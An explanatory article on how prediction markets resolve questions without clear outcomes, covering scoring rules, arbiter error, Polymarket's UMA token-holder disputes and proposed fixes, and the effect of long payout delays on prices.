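# How prediction markets settle questions that have no clear outcome

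## What settles a prediction market

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on the answer to a question, usually one about the future. The price of a contract is also a forecast, since anyone who thinks it is wrong can profit by trading against it. Universities, companies and online platforms have run such markets on elections, sales figures and film revenues, and the markets have a good record on questions of this kind. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, cites a count in which the Iowa Electronic Markets were more accurate than major opinion polls on US presidential elections in 451 of 591 comparisons.

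Elections suit prediction markets well because voting ends on a known date and almost everybody accepts the count. Many questions that people would like to price have no such ending. The answer may be decades away, or nobody will pay for the experiment that would show it. A market on such a question still has to pay somebody, and whatever decides the payout determines what the traders are forecasting.

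### The contract and its price

The simplest contract is a yes/no share. A yes share pays 1 dollar if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no, and a no share does the reverse. The dollar comes from the traders. In an example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, one person pays 75 cents for yes and another pays 25 cents for no, and one of them will collect the combined dollar.

Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, explain why the price can be read as a probability. A risk-neutral trader, who cares only about her average gain, should buy yes shares at any price below the probability she assigns to yes and sell at any price above it. If she believes that probability is 60 percent and a share costs 50 cents, she expects to gain an average of 10 cents per share. Her buying pushes the price up, and she stops when it reaches 60 cents. Trading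 across the market stops when nobody with money left thinks the price is worth correcting.

Real markets fall short of that ideal. Fees wipe out small profits, and few people will spend an afternoon researching a market with 100 dollars in it. A share also has no single price. In *SoK*, a survey of prediction markets that run on blockchains (shared public ledgers), Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025) point out that buyers offer one price and sellers ask a higher one, and that the figure on a website may be the midpoint or just the last sale. They call the price a proxy for the probability, which seems about right.

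They define a contract as a set of possible outcomes, a rule for what each share pays under each outcome, and a date. A separate resolution function returns nothing before that date and one fixed outcome from then on, and holders redeem their shares according to that outcome. The definition does not require the returned outcome to match what happened in the world.

The *resolution source* is the event, proof, later forecast, vote or judge that decides a market's payout. The *arbiter* is the person, group or program whose answer to the question is final for payment, and the *verdict* is that answer. The *ground truth* is the true answer, whether or not anyone can observe it. Even a public event may need an arbiter. Rahman and colleagues mention a bet on the colour of the drink that players would pour over the winning coach at the 2014 Super Bowl. The players drenched him twice, with drinks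 of different colours, and the bettors disagreed about which one counted.

### Paying for a better forecast

Yes/no shares need a second trader to take the other side. Scoring rules come from the simpler problem of how to pay one forecaster so that they earn the most by reporting honestly. The obvious formula, which pays q dollars if the answer is yes and 1 − q dollars if it is no, where q is the reported probability of yes, rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes the probability of yes is 70 percent earns 58 cents on average by reporting 70 percent, and 70 cents by reporting 100 percent.

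A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula under which a forecaster expects most by reporting the probability they believe. The logarithmic rule is one of them. It pays ln(q) if the answer is yes and ln(1 − q) if it is no, so that a forecaster who believes p expects

p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q).

The slope of this expression in q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only where q = p. Any other report lowers the expected payment. (Logarithms of numbers below 1 are negative, so the client adds a fixed fee to make the job worth taking; the fee has no effect on the best report.)

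Hanson turned the rule into a market. Anyone may replace the current report with a new one, provided they take over the payment due to the last person who reported. Each trader then receives the score of the new report minus the score of the old one. This is a *market scoring rule*: a proper scoring rule that pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast. In the logarithmic version a trader who moves the probability from q_old to q_new receives

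b × ln(q_new/q_old),

where both probabilities are those of the outcome that the arbiter declares, and b is a constant that sets the size of the stakes.

Let b be 100 dollars, and let the market stand at 50 percent. A trader who believes the probability of yes is 80 percent moves the market to 80. If the verdict is yes, she receives 100 × ln(0.8/0.5), or 47.00 dollars. If the verdict is no, she receives 100 × ln(0.2/0.5), a loss of 91.63 dollars, because her trade lowered the probability of no from 50 percent to 20. Based on her own belief, she expects to gain 0.8 × 47.00 − 0.2 × 91.63 = 19.27 dollars. She would expect to gain 16.70 dollars if she had moved the market only to 70 percent, and 14.83 if she had moved it to 90.

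On a trading platform, the same move looks like an ordinary purchase. She pays 91.63 dollars for 138.63 yes shares, about 66 cents each, and each share pays a dollar if the verdict is yes. Chen and Vaughan describe this equivalence and the cost to the market's sponsor. Each trader in effect pays off the one before, so the sponsor pays only for the difference between the opening forecast and the last one. For a yes/no market that opens at 50 percent, the sponsor pays at most b × ln(2), here 69.31 dollars, however many people trade. Under the rule, traders also cannot forecast exactly zero, because a trader who did so and was wrong would owe an infinite sum.

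*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) states that the guarantee of honesty requires the trader to be risk-neutral and "myopic", that is, concerned only with the payoff from the current round. A trader who expects to come back may gain by misleading the others first. Hanson acknowledges this temptation but cites theory that implies repeated payment of this kind should still bring people to common estimates in the end.

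### The verdict and the truth

In all of these formulas, a trader's payment depends on the outcome the arbiter declares, and what really happened matters only through its effect on that verdict. The ideal price, which well-informed traders would reach if they paid no fees and were indifferent to risk, is therefore the probability of a yes verdict given what they know. This may differ from the probability that the answer is yes.

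How far apart the two lie depends on the errors that traders expect:

P(yes verdict) = P(true) × P(yes verdict if true) + P(false) × P(yes verdict if false).

Suppose traders think a claim is 90 percent likely to be true, and they expect this arbiter to declare yes for 80 percent of true claims like it and 5 percent of false ones. The price should then be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 72.5 percent. A trader who raises it to 90 percent because that is the probability that the claim is true should expect to lose about 12 dollars at b = 100. The payment formula is designed to reward accuracy about the arbiter's verdict rather than about the truth.

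The probability traders give to a claim being true matches the probability they give to the arbiter ruling it true if they trust the arbiter never to err, or if the errors they expect in each direction happen to cancel. An arbiter who errs equally often both ways pushes every price toward 50 percent. With a 10 percent error rate, a contract that pays $1 trades at 90 cents even when traders are certain the claim is true. Someone who sees only a price of 72.5 cents cannot tell how much traders doubt the claim and how much they doubt the arbiter. If a market can pay traders only for truths its arbiter recognises, then a fallible arbiter limits every market that relies on one, though this argument needs testing against real designs.

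Platforms themselves blur the distinction between an event happening and a market resolving YES. The FAQ for Manifold, where users trade in a play currency called mana, first describes prices as the probability that the underlying event will happen. It later describes a price of 75 percent as a 75 percent chance that the market "will resolve YES". Only the second description is exact. The difference is easy to see on Manifold because a market's creator also resolves it, using their own judgment, and moderators overturn the result only in exceptional circumstances.

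On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines a market on whether by 2050 there will be an AI that he personally considers human-level. Traders would have to price in the chance that he judges badly or cheats. He thinks that chance may be small, since he could explain his standards in advance and has a reputation to lose. But he also gives an example of how distrust can keep a price wrong. If a trader sees a 10 percent error in the price, but also a 15 percent chance that the platform will collapse, steal the money or resolve the question wrongly, the trader loses money on average by correcting the error.

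### Four kinds of hard question

When the truth is available, there is little reason to pay people based on anything else. Lehmann (2025) makes this point in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment schemes, noting that under a proper scoring rule a risk-neutral forecaster does best by being honest whatever other people report, and that schemes that compare people with one another lose this property. Problems arise when the arbiter cannot simply look up the truth, which can happen in at least four ways.

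The answer may come far in the future. Thermometers will record the outcome of a market on the climate in 2100, but most of today's traders will be dead by then. The market could in principle be settled at that point, if people could be persuaded to wait that long.

Waiting longer does not settle a question about a policy that a government did not adopt, such as how many people would have died in an epidemic if schools had stayed open. The evidence on what would have happened is indirect at best, so a market can pay only on an estimate of the answer, such as an expert's.

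With enough money, on the other hand, a laboratory could settle whether a published experiment replicates by running it again. But rerunning every study in a journal would cost far more than the forecasts are worth. Because the obstacle is cost, this is the most tractable of the four cases. Lehmann notes that a forecaster still has reason to be honest about ten studies if there is some chance that a laboratory will rerun at least one of them.

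Some questions depend on values. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a market might usefully answer whether people will look back on a plan in ten years and agree that it was a mistake. Two people with the same facts can disagree about that because they wanted different things from the plan. Such a question may have no correct answer apart from somebody's standard, in which case choosing an arbiter partly means choosing a standard.

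The kinds overlap, and even a carefully worded question may need an arbiter. The forecasting site Metaculus once defined a general AI system by four tests, one of which was to assemble a scale model of a particular Ferrari. According to the rules quoted by Astral Codex Ten, the last resort for resolving the question was still a majority vote of its author and two experts he chose. Lehmann raises a different problem. Experts who are to be paid after the fact for predicting a global catastrophe would find the payment worthless if they were right.

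### What can act as a resolution source

A public record can settle a market directly if it shows the outcome, such as the sum held in a blockchain service on a given day. The platform's staff can rule, as is usual on centralised exchanges, or the person who wrote the question can, as on Manifold. An outside organisation can also supply the result, and the Associated Press has experimented with publishing US election results on a blockchain for this purpose. A network of reporters can each submit a figure, from which a program takes the median. In a *token vote*, holders of a digital token decide, with votes weighted by the amount held. A language model can read the evidence and return an answer. A proof can settle a mathematical claim, if someone finds one. A measurable proxy can stand in for a value that nobody knows how to measure. In a *random audit*, an expensive judge examines a randomly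 chosen fraction of the questions. *Peer prediction* pays people by comparing their reports with those of others, without knowing the true answer. A *self-resolving market* pays out on its own later forecasts or prices, without using an outside outcome.

Rahman and colleagues expect most blockchain markets to use several of these in sequence. In such a market, somebody proposes an answer, anyone may dispute it, and a vote decides the dispute. An administrator may be able to overrule the vote. The last resort is the courts, which cannot undo a wrong verdict but can award damages.

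### Markets that end without a yes or a no

Sometimes the resolution source produces no answer. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gives an idea of how often, using Manifold's public records of yes/no markets with at least two traders and a closing date before July 2026. Of 87,457 markets about external events, 4.6 percent were cancelled, 1.8 percent resolved to a probability and 2.8 percent had no resolution, so 9.2 percent in total had no yes or no answer. Of 6,475 markets in which users asked about their own lives ("Will I finish my thesis?"), the figures were 5.0, 1.3 and 1.7 percent, or 8.0 percent in total. Most of these questions were presumably meant to have a clear answer, so the rate could well be higher for deliberately hard ones.

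What happens to the stakes varies from case to case. On Manifold, only moderators and staff can cancel a market. When they do, traders get back the mana they put in, and anyone who had already sold shares at a profit has to return the profit, even if that leaves a negative balance. Because cancellation undoes the trades, a sensible trader ignores that possibility when deciding what to pay. The ideal price is therefore the probability of a yes verdict *given that the market gets a yes or a no*, which can mislead people about how likely yes is overall. Suppose yes and no are equally likely, but half of the yes cases are canceled because the evidence is murky, and none of the no cases are. Only a third of the settled markets then end in yes, so the price should be 33 cents even though the chance of yes is 50%.

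Resolving a market to a probability leaves the trades in place and splits the payout between yes and no shares. If the creator picks 30 percent, each yes share pays 0.30 mana and each no share pays 0.70. Traders who foresee this price shares at their average payout. If they expect a 60 percent chance of a full yes and a 40 percent chance of a resolution at 50 percent, a yes share trades at 0.80 mana, even though a yes verdict has only a 60 percent chance. If a market closes and nobody resolves it, traders can neither collect nor sell until somebody does.

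Markets that don't end in yes or no also limit how well anyone can check accuracy. Among the external markets that did, Chen and colleagues found that yes occurred only 1.0 percentage point less often than the final prices implied. If all the remaining markets in the count had ended in no, the prices would have been 4.7 points too high on average. If they had all ended in yes, the prices would have been 4.6 points too low. Both calculations assume that the creators' verdicts were correct, which is hard to check for markets about users' own lives. When two coders judged from the titles whether outsiders could verify the outcome, they agreed only 55 percent of the time.

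## Polymarket: disputed bets decided by token holders

Polymarket is one of the largest prediction markets. Its users trade yes/no shares on elections, wars and company announcements, and pay in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. Most of its competitors rule on unclear outcomes themselves, but Polymarket passes them to UMA, a separate service that settles them by a vote among holders of its token, also called UMA.

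Polymarket's own staff decided disputes in its early years. According to a May 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Mint, the company handed them over to token holders in early 2022, when it settled allegations by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission that it had broken US rules. Leaving disputes to a scattered group of token holders strengthened Polymarket's argument that it was an offshore platform outside US regulation. In its terms of use, Polymarket disclaims responsibility for disputes over how contracts resolve.

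### From a proposal to a vote

Once events seem to have answered a question, somebody proposes an answer and puts up a bond, typically 750 dollars. Anyone may challenge the proposal within two hours. If nobody does, the answer becomes final, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A proposer who turns out to be wrong or too early loses the bond. Nobody has to check an unchallenged answer, so this step protects traders only if someone is watching and can put up 750 dollars to challenge a bad proposal.

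A challenger puts up a bond of the same size. According to Polymarket, the first challenge sends the question back for a second proposal, and only a challenge to that proposal leads to a vote. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reconstructed Polymarket's blockchain records and found a median wait for the second proposal of 5 to 48 minutes, depending on which version of the software handled the market.

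Before a vote, traders and token holders argue for 24 to 48 hours on the chat platform Discord. Voting takes another 48 hours. According to *Voting*, UMA's guide for token holders, voters submit encrypted votes on the first day and reveal them on the second, so that nobody can simply copy other people's votes. Besides yes and no, voters can answer "too early", which keeps the market open, or "unknown", which splits the payout evenly.

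Few questions get this far. Nechepurenko counted 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes, or about one dispute per hundred proposals. Most votes are also less dramatic than the famous cases. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, classified 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 and found that 54 percent ended in "too early", which means voters decided only that somebody had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one. Another 25 percent ended in yes, 19 percent in no and 2 percent in "unknown".

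The vote is normally final, but Polymarket has overruled UMA on rare occasions. In 2024, according to Crypto Valley Journal, Polymarket compensated yes holders after a vote on whether Barron Trump had been involved in a cryptocurrency. *UMIP173 -Approve DVM Upgrade to DVM 2.0*, UMA's proposal for its current voting system, includes an emergency procedure for bypassing the vote.

### Why voters try to predict the majority

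To vote, a holder must stake tokens, which means locking them up with UMA. UMA takes 0.1 percent of a voter's stake for each wrong or missed vote and distributes it among those who voted correctly, in proportion to their stakes. UMA counts a vote as correct if it matches the majority's. OpenZeppelin (2022), a security firm that audited the system, describes the penalty as a transfer of stake from minority voters and absentees to majority voters.

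Suppose a voter has staked 100,000 tokens and is 90 percent sure that the right answer is no, but thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the majority will vote yes. She would lose 100 tokens for voting with the losing side, so her expected penalty is 80 tokens if she votes no and 20 if she votes yes. Her opinion of the facts affects this calculation only if it helps her predict how others will vote.

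The reward also encourages the same choice, but it is small. If everyone votes and 87 percent of the tokens are on one side, the winners split the penalties paid by holders of the other 13 percent. Each winner earns about 0.015 percent of their stake, roughly a seventh of the rate the losers pay.

UMA's upgrade proposal calls this a "schelling point" system, after the economist Thomas Schelling. A Schelling point is an answer that people choose because each expects the others to choose it, as two friends who have lost each other in a city might both go to the main station. When the facts are plain, the true answer is the obvious choice, and a voter who expects the others to vote honestly does best by doing the same. But the payment also rewards a false answer if enough voters expect it to win. Encrypting the votes helps less than it might, because voters have already discussed the case in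 public for a day or two. Some traders also try to predict UMA's ruling from signals given by UMA.rocks, a startup whose committee votes on behalf of holders who pool their tokens. It accounted for 8 percent of votes in recent disputes.

UMA set the size of the penalty mainly to get token holders to vote. According to UMA's *DVM 2.0* documentation, a holder who never votes, or always votes wrongly, should lose roughly as much in penalties as they earn from staking. That may be enough to get people to vote, but it hardly deters someone with money in the market. A holder with tokens worth a million dollars risks 1,000 dollars by voting with the minority, which is little compared with a 50,000-dollar bet, and loses nothing if their side wins the vote.

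Traders have to predict how the token holders will vote, and each token holder has reason to base their vote on how they expect the others to vote.

### A wrong fact: the Ukraine mineral deal

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. It had about $7 million in trading volume, and Liu and colleagues use it as their main example of a failed settlement. No qualifying agreement existed when someone proposed settling it as yes. A challenger objected, and the question went to a vote of UMA token holders, who accepted yes although on the public evidence they should have chosen "too early".

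A single actor cast 25 percent of the votes, according to Crypto Valley Journal. A news report cited by Liu and colleagues says Polymarket described the episode as an "unprecedented" governance attack. But Liu and colleagues say it takes 65 percent to decide a UMA vote, so other holders must have voted yes as well. They may have misread the news or had bets of their own, or they may have seen a large holder act and expected that side to win. In the third case, the penalty would be working as designed, though it is impossible to tell from the published totals how many voters reasoned that way.

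Liu and colleagues also explain why someone might attack a market when everybody knows the correct answer. Once the outcome is clear, shares on the losing side trade near zero. At 3 cents each, 100,000 of them cost $3,000, and they pay $100,000 if token holders vote for the wrong outcome. Accurate prices therefore make the attack cheaper, because the attacker buys the losing shares.

### A true event confirmed too late: Strategy's bitcoin

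Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, owns more than 840,000 bitcoin and had not sold any since December 2022. Trading in a contract titled "MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026?" exceeded $60 million. The deadline was 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time that day. Strategy's executive chairman, Michael Saylor, had already said on an earnings call that the company would probably sell some bitcoin to pay a dividend.

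Between 26 and 31 May, Strategy sold 32 bitcoin, or 0.0038 percent of its holding, for about 2.5 million dollars. It disclosed the sale in a regulatory filing on 1 June, the day after the deadline. The filing covered sales up to 4 p.m. Eastern Time on 31 May, so the sale clearly came before the deadline.

Somebody had proposed "no" as the answer before traders noticed the filing. After a challenge, somebody proposed "no" again, and a second challenge sent the question to the token holders. Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* quotes a note Polymarket added to the market. The note ends, "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The price of a "yes" share fell below 1 cent, and the token holders voted "no."

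Under that reading, traders were betting on whether Strategy would sell bitcoin *and* the public would learn of it by the end of May. An employee who knew about the sale and bought yes shares on 30 May would have lost money even though the sale had happened. Contracts on the same question with deadlines of 30 June and 31 December resolved to yes without a dispute because the filing was public by then.

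The yes side seems to have had the better argument from the wording. Protos notes that the rules referred to when the sale occurred and did not require the company to announce it by then. The evidence was also available before the vote. The strict reading has some merit, because a market has to close at some point, and if late evidence counts, somebody must decide how long to wait for it. One trader, who had paid about 35,000 dollars for some 50,000 yes shares, or around 70 cents each, filed a legal claim. Another trader put the loss on the yes side at about 500,000 dollars.

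Unlike in the Ukrainian dispute, both sides accepted the same facts about the sale, so better fact-checking by the voters would have changed nothing. The voters needed a rule for evidence that arrives after the deadline.

### An ambiguous rule: "permanent" peace with Iran

Two weeks later, Polymarket had a much larger dispute over whether the United States and Iran had agreed to a "permanent peace deal" by 15 June. Orrery's *US x Iran permanent peace deal by June 15, 2026?* (2026) preserves the rules. An agreement had to explicitly indicate that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", or use equivalent language. Temporary agreements, such as an extension of the April ceasefire, did not count. By the deadline, either both countries had to have signed or formally adopted a written agreement, or both governments had to have publicly confirmed that they had "definitively established"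 an agreement.

On 14 June President Trump wrote that the deal was complete, and Iran's Supreme National Security Council later confirmed that the two countries had finalised a memorandum of understanding. In it, they promised an "immediate and permanent end to military operations" and committed to negotiating a final agreement within 60 days. The memorandum left Iran's nuclear programme and the sanctions against the country unsettled.

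Somebody proposed yes on the Sunday night. Challengers objected that an arrangement with a 60-day negotiating period was temporary, and that nobody had signed anything by the deadline. CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?* reports their claim that the formal signing came only on 17 June, when Trump appeared to sign beside the French president. The rules favoured yes on the signature question, because public confirmation by both governments was enough without one. It was much harder to say whether the parties had confirmed a *permanent* peace, since the memorandum contained language supporting both answers.

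On 17 June, while voting was under way, Trump told reporters that if he did not like the memorandum, "we'll go back to shooting at them". The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reports that more than 99 percent of the voting power had backed yes by that morning. The vote ended in yes, and the market paid out as if the two countries had made a permanent peace by 15 June. Frances writes in *US Iran Prediction Market Odds Hit 97%* that both sides then violated the memorandum and that Trump declared it over by early July. The rules concerned what the two governments had agreed and did not require the peace to last, so the collapse does not make the verdict wrong.

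Omer Agniyahu, a trader who lost about 2,300 dollars, calculated that the seven largest holders cast 50.3 percent of the votes, all of them reportedly for yes. He concluded that these seven had effectively decided the market, a conclusion he has an interest in. However, if the 99 percent margin held to the end, nearly all of the smaller holders' votes were also for yes, and yes would have won without the seven. The smaller holders may have read the memorandum the same way as the seven, or they may have expected the seven to choose yes and followed to avoid the penalty. The vote count would be the same either way.

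Trading continued throughout the dispute. 杨, in *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, points out that this let investors bet on the dispute itself. The report put trading in the 15 June contract at $66 million shortly after the first challenge. The Block reported more than $120 million two days later, and CTech's final figure is $177 million, out of $479 million for all the deadlines on offer. These totals count every purchase and sale, so they overstate the money at risk. If the figures are comparable, well over half of the trading in that contract happened after the dispute began, when the remaining uncertainty was mainly about how UMA's voters would interpret the word "permanent".

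### Who votes, and what they have at stake

UMA's rules don't stop people from voting on a market in which they have money. The Wall Street Journal compared Polymarket accounts with blockchain records and found that, over the previous year, at least 60 percent of active UMA voters could be linked directly to a Polymarket account. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes.

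James Fry, a spokesman for Risk Labs, which oversees UMA, replied that the foundation had never seen credible evidence of manipulation. He said the complaints came from a small number of traders who had lost money and wanted someone to blame. A Polymarket spokeswoman said that only 0.2 percent of the platform's contracts trigger a UMA vote, and that UMA spreads authority across the market instead of giving it to a single decision maker.

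The Journal's figures are better evidence of the opportunity for misconduct than of misconduct itself. As reported, a dispute counts toward the 300 even if the voter with a stake had only a small bet and too few tokens to affect the result. Links to trading accounts prove little by themselves, since people who follow prediction markets are the most likely to own the token. But both figures could be too low, because a voter can trade through a second wallet that nobody has connected to the first. The concentration figure doesn't depend on linking voters to trades, and it is hard to reconcile with Polymarket's description of dispersed authority. It also matches an earlier Bloomberg analysis, which found that nine wallets controlled more than half of the tokens used in these votes.

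The 0.2 percent figure is reassuring about the typical contract, but it counts a contract on a football match the same as the Iran market. The number of disputes is also rising. By the time of the Journal's report, more than 1,150 Polymarket bets had led to disputes in 2026, more than in all of 2025. The way token holders are expected to vote can also settle markets that never reach a vote, because anyone deciding whether to propose an answer, or to risk 750 dollars on a challenge, has to consider how the token holders would rule.

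A voter known as Scout defended trading in disputes while voting on them, which he told the Journal he did routinely. He argued that traders have a reason to study a dispute properly, while voters with nothing at stake spend "five minutes max" on it. UMA.rocks had dismissed him from its committee over allegations of past market manipulation. He denied manipulating markets or pushing for plainly wrong results.

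He has a point about effort, since reading the evidence carefully may take an hour and UMA pays a small voter almost nothing for it. But a bet gives traders a reason to be accurate only until they place it. Someone who studies the case, concludes that yes is right and buys yes shares will then gain from a yes verdict whatever new evidence appears. Someone who bought shares before the dispute began was never impartial about it.

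Garrick Wilhelm, a new user from British Columbia, bet 567 dollars that Israel and Hezbollah would not agree to a ceasefire. Israel then reached a truce with the Lebanese government. Wilhelm lost his bet because holders of 87 percent of the voting tokens decided that the truce covered Hezbollah. He had read the rules carefully and still thinks the token holders were wrong. The episode shows no sign of manipulation, but a trader had to know whether token holders would count a truce with the Lebanese government as a ceasefire with Hezbollah.

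### Rules that change after trading starts

Polymarket tries to prevent some of these disputes by adding notes to its rules, under the heading "Additional context", when unforeseen circumstances arise after trading has begun. It calls such cases rare, and Nechepurenko's figures are broadly consistent with this. He found 1,549 clarifications from the markets' creators among 185,550 questions on the blockchain, fewer than one per hundred.

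He also looked at when the clarifications arrived. Each market sends UMA a request for an answer, and on newer versions of the software this typically happens days before anybody proposes one. In 1,426 of the 1,711 links he could establish between a clarification and a request (83 percent), the clarification came after the request but before the first proposal. That is better than changing the rules in the middle of a dispute, because the formal process of choosing an answer had not yet begun.

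A clarification may still come too late for a trader who bought shares under the earlier wording. The timing also doesn't show whether a clarification came before or after the event it concerned, because Nechepurenko didn't have records for the whole set of when outside evidence became public. A note that defines "sell" in April and one that defines it after the company has sold could both fall within the 83 percent. The second kind can move money between traders who bet in good faith. In the Strategy dispute, Polymarket added its note after the deadline but before token holders voted.

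Stricter wording would help, but it has limits. One Polymarket contract was a bet on whether the US Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, would cut 3 billion dollars of diversity contracts before March. The rules named doge-tracker.com as the source of the figure. The site showed more than 3 billion dollars, but according to Protos the number rested on false claims by the department. Even with a clear rule, voters had to choose between following the source traders had agreed to and going by what the department had actually cut.

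### Proposed repairs

The simplest proposal is that Polymarket should decide disputes itself. Nic Carter, a partner at the investment firm Castle Island Ventures, told the Journal that the responsibility belonged to the company and not to anonymous token holders. Kalshi, its main US-regulated competitor, already works this way. If Polymarket did the same, traders could hold a named organisation responsible, but they would have to trust it, and its staff would need to examine many markets. Another platform, Hyperliquid, settles its markets with automated news feeds and has no token vote. Feeds work well for questions such as the price of bitcoin at noon, but they and other programs that cannot interpret language are less useful for deciding whether a memorandum is permanent (a later section covers AI arbiters).

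In *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (2017), Rupert Freeman, Sébastien Lahaie and David Pennock keep a group of arbiters but change how the market pays them and what it does with their answers. The arbiters may hold shares in the market they judge. The market pays them from trading fees by peer prediction, which compares their answers with one another. Freeman and colleagues designed these payments to outweigh, under stated conditions, an arbiter's interest in the bet. UMA's penalty uses a cruder comparison, based only on whether each voter joined the majority.

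Their mechanism also turns the arbiters' reports into a fractional outcome. If seven of ten arbiters report yes, a yes share might pay 70 cents. A single dishonest report would then move the payout by 10 cents, while in a close vote under UMA's system a few extra tokens can move it by a full dollar. This makes buying the last few votes less attractive. However, one mistaken arbiter reduces every winner's payout, even when the facts are plain. Liu and colleagues leave the proposal out of their comparison because current platforms pay on a yes or a no.

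They propose a larger penalty instead. In UMA's system, the side that wins a vote is correct by definition, so a successful attacker pays nothing. Liu and colleagues would let a separate reviewer examine the vote afterwards and take the stake of anyone who had backed a false answer. They require that the stake an attacker would lose be at least as large as the profit from the attack:

required stake = possible gain ÷ share of the vote needed to win.

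If a false result could earn an attacker 1 million dollars and the winning share is 65 percent, voters must put up at least 1.54 million dollars before the vote can go ahead. Anyone who controls 65 percent of that amount has 1 million dollars to lose. The same tokens may back several markets at once, within limits. For example, a voter with 1 million dollars could be the sole backer of either of two markets that each need 600,000 dollars, but not both.

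A dispute would begin, as now, with a proposal and a challenge. The system would use the value of the bets still open to estimate the possible gain, and announce a reward for voting. Voters would then decide how much to stake, and the market would wait if they offered too little. After the vote, traders would receive their money at once, but the voters' stakes would stay locked while anyone could post a bond and appeal to the reviewer. The reviewer could confiscate stakes to compensate the people who had lost out, but would not reverse the original payout.

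Liu and colleagues estimated the cost of this arrangement for 3,029 Polymarket markets that had gone to a UMA vote, using the bets open when each dispute began and the token holdings at the time. They excluded 24 markets because the combined stakes of all UMA voters would have been too small to secure them. For the rest, they simulated voters whose average cost of checking the evidence was 20 cents (with the help of AI), 1 dollar (about 5 minutes of human work) or 4 dollars (about 20 minutes). For 99 percent of the markets, a total reward of about 20, 120 or 480 dollars respectively was enough to attract the required stake. All three amounts are below the usual 750-dollar bond.

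These sums are low partly because the design needs few voters, and paying a few people to check the evidence costs little. In most markets, one or a few large holders could supply enough stake. Voting power would therefore remain concentrated, as the Journal criticised, and the design would rely on voters' fear of confiscation instead of a wide spread of votes. The simulation also assumes that voters who accept the reward check the evidence and learn the right answer, so it does not cover a large holder who guesses without checking. The possible gain is estimated from the bets open when the dispute starts, but it could change because Polymarket keeps trading open during disputes.

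Most of the protection comes from the reviewer. Liu and colleagues assume that somebody appeals every manipulated result in time, and that the reviewer then recognises the false answer and punishes the right voters. If attackers expect the reviewer to miss half of their attacks, the expected penalty is only half of the stake, and some attacks become profitable again. Markets too large for the available stake would skip the token holders and go directly to the reviewer, so traders would have to trust the reviewer alone when the most money was at stake.

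Even a perfect reviewer could apply the penalty only where a false answer exists. Liu and colleagues therefore exclude ambiguous markets, and their examples include the Strategy contract and a dispute over whether the clothes Volodymyr Zelenskyy wore to a NATO meeting counted as a suit. The Iran contract also seems ambiguous, so of the three large disputes, only the one about Ukraine clearly fits the model. If a platform used the design for the other two, voters could lose their entire stake for reading a rule differently from the reviewer. They would then have a much stronger reason to predict the reviewer's interpretation than they now have to predict the majority's, and traders would have to predict the reviewer's too.

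## Interest on open positions: an attempt to price questions years away

The Polymarket disputes arose because token holders could read the evidence or the rules in more than one way. A price can also mislead when the payout is years away, even if nobody will dispute the answer. A trader who buys a share gives up the interest that the money could have earned elsewhere before the payout.

Take a contract that pays out in ten years and has a perfectly reliable arbiter. Everybody agrees that the probability of yes is 90 percent, and a bank pays 5 percent interest a year. A dollar in the bank grows to 1.63 dollars over the ten years, so a dollar that arrives at the end is worth 1/1.05^10, or about 61 cents, today. A risk-neutral buyer who intends to hold a share to the end will therefore pay at most

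0.9 × 0.61 = 0.55 dollars for yes, and

0.1 × 0.61 = 0.06 dollars for no.

A no price of 6 cents corresponds to a yes price of 94 cents. When yes trades between 55 and 94 cents, neither share is worth buying. At 70 cents, everyone can see that yes is 20 cents too cheap, but a buyer would earn only about 2.5 percent a year on average, half of what the bank pays. People who already hold shares would also rather have the cash. Polymarket lets anyone turn a yes share and a no share back into a dollar, so yes and no holders can cash out together, and every share can be redeemed without the price changing.

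In this example, the price can be as much as 35 cents below the true probability but only 4 cents above it. For an event with a probability of 10 percent, the larger error is upward, and the price can be anywhere from 6 to 45 cents. Delay therefore tends to leave contracts on likely events underpriced and those on unlikely events overpriced.

### Signs of the discount in real prices

In March 2025, Polymarket traders put the chance that Jesus Christ would return that year at 3 percent. Eric Neyman, in *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* (2025), calculated that someone could win over $13,000 by betting against it, but would have to lock up more than $1 million until the end of the year. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, note that "No" shares traded at around 96 cents for months. Buying at that price returned about 4.2 percent, so traders could be practically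 certain of the answer and still refuse to pay more.

Gebele and Matthes model a price as the probability of a payout multiplied by a discount for the wait. Yes and no prices add up to a dollar, but the two discounted values in the example above add up to 61 cents, so the formula can hold for only one side of a market at a time. They apply it to near-certain Polymarket contracts, meaning those in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for a week and the price did not later reverse sharply.

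Across 4,273 such markets, favourites won more often than their prices implied, and the gap grew by about 1.7 percentage points for every extra 100 days until settlement. Correcting the prices for the wait removed 48 percent of that growth when the average discount rate was about 3 percent a year, and 88 percent when it was about 7 percent.

The upper figure is probably too high, because the estimated discount also includes any real doubt about the outcome. The choice of markets may also create part of the pattern. Leaving out markets with sharp reversals removes many favourites that later lost, and a long market has more time for a reversal. But *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) also found that, long before settlement, favourites were underpriced and longshots overpriced in every subject area it examined.

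### An experiment with simulated traders

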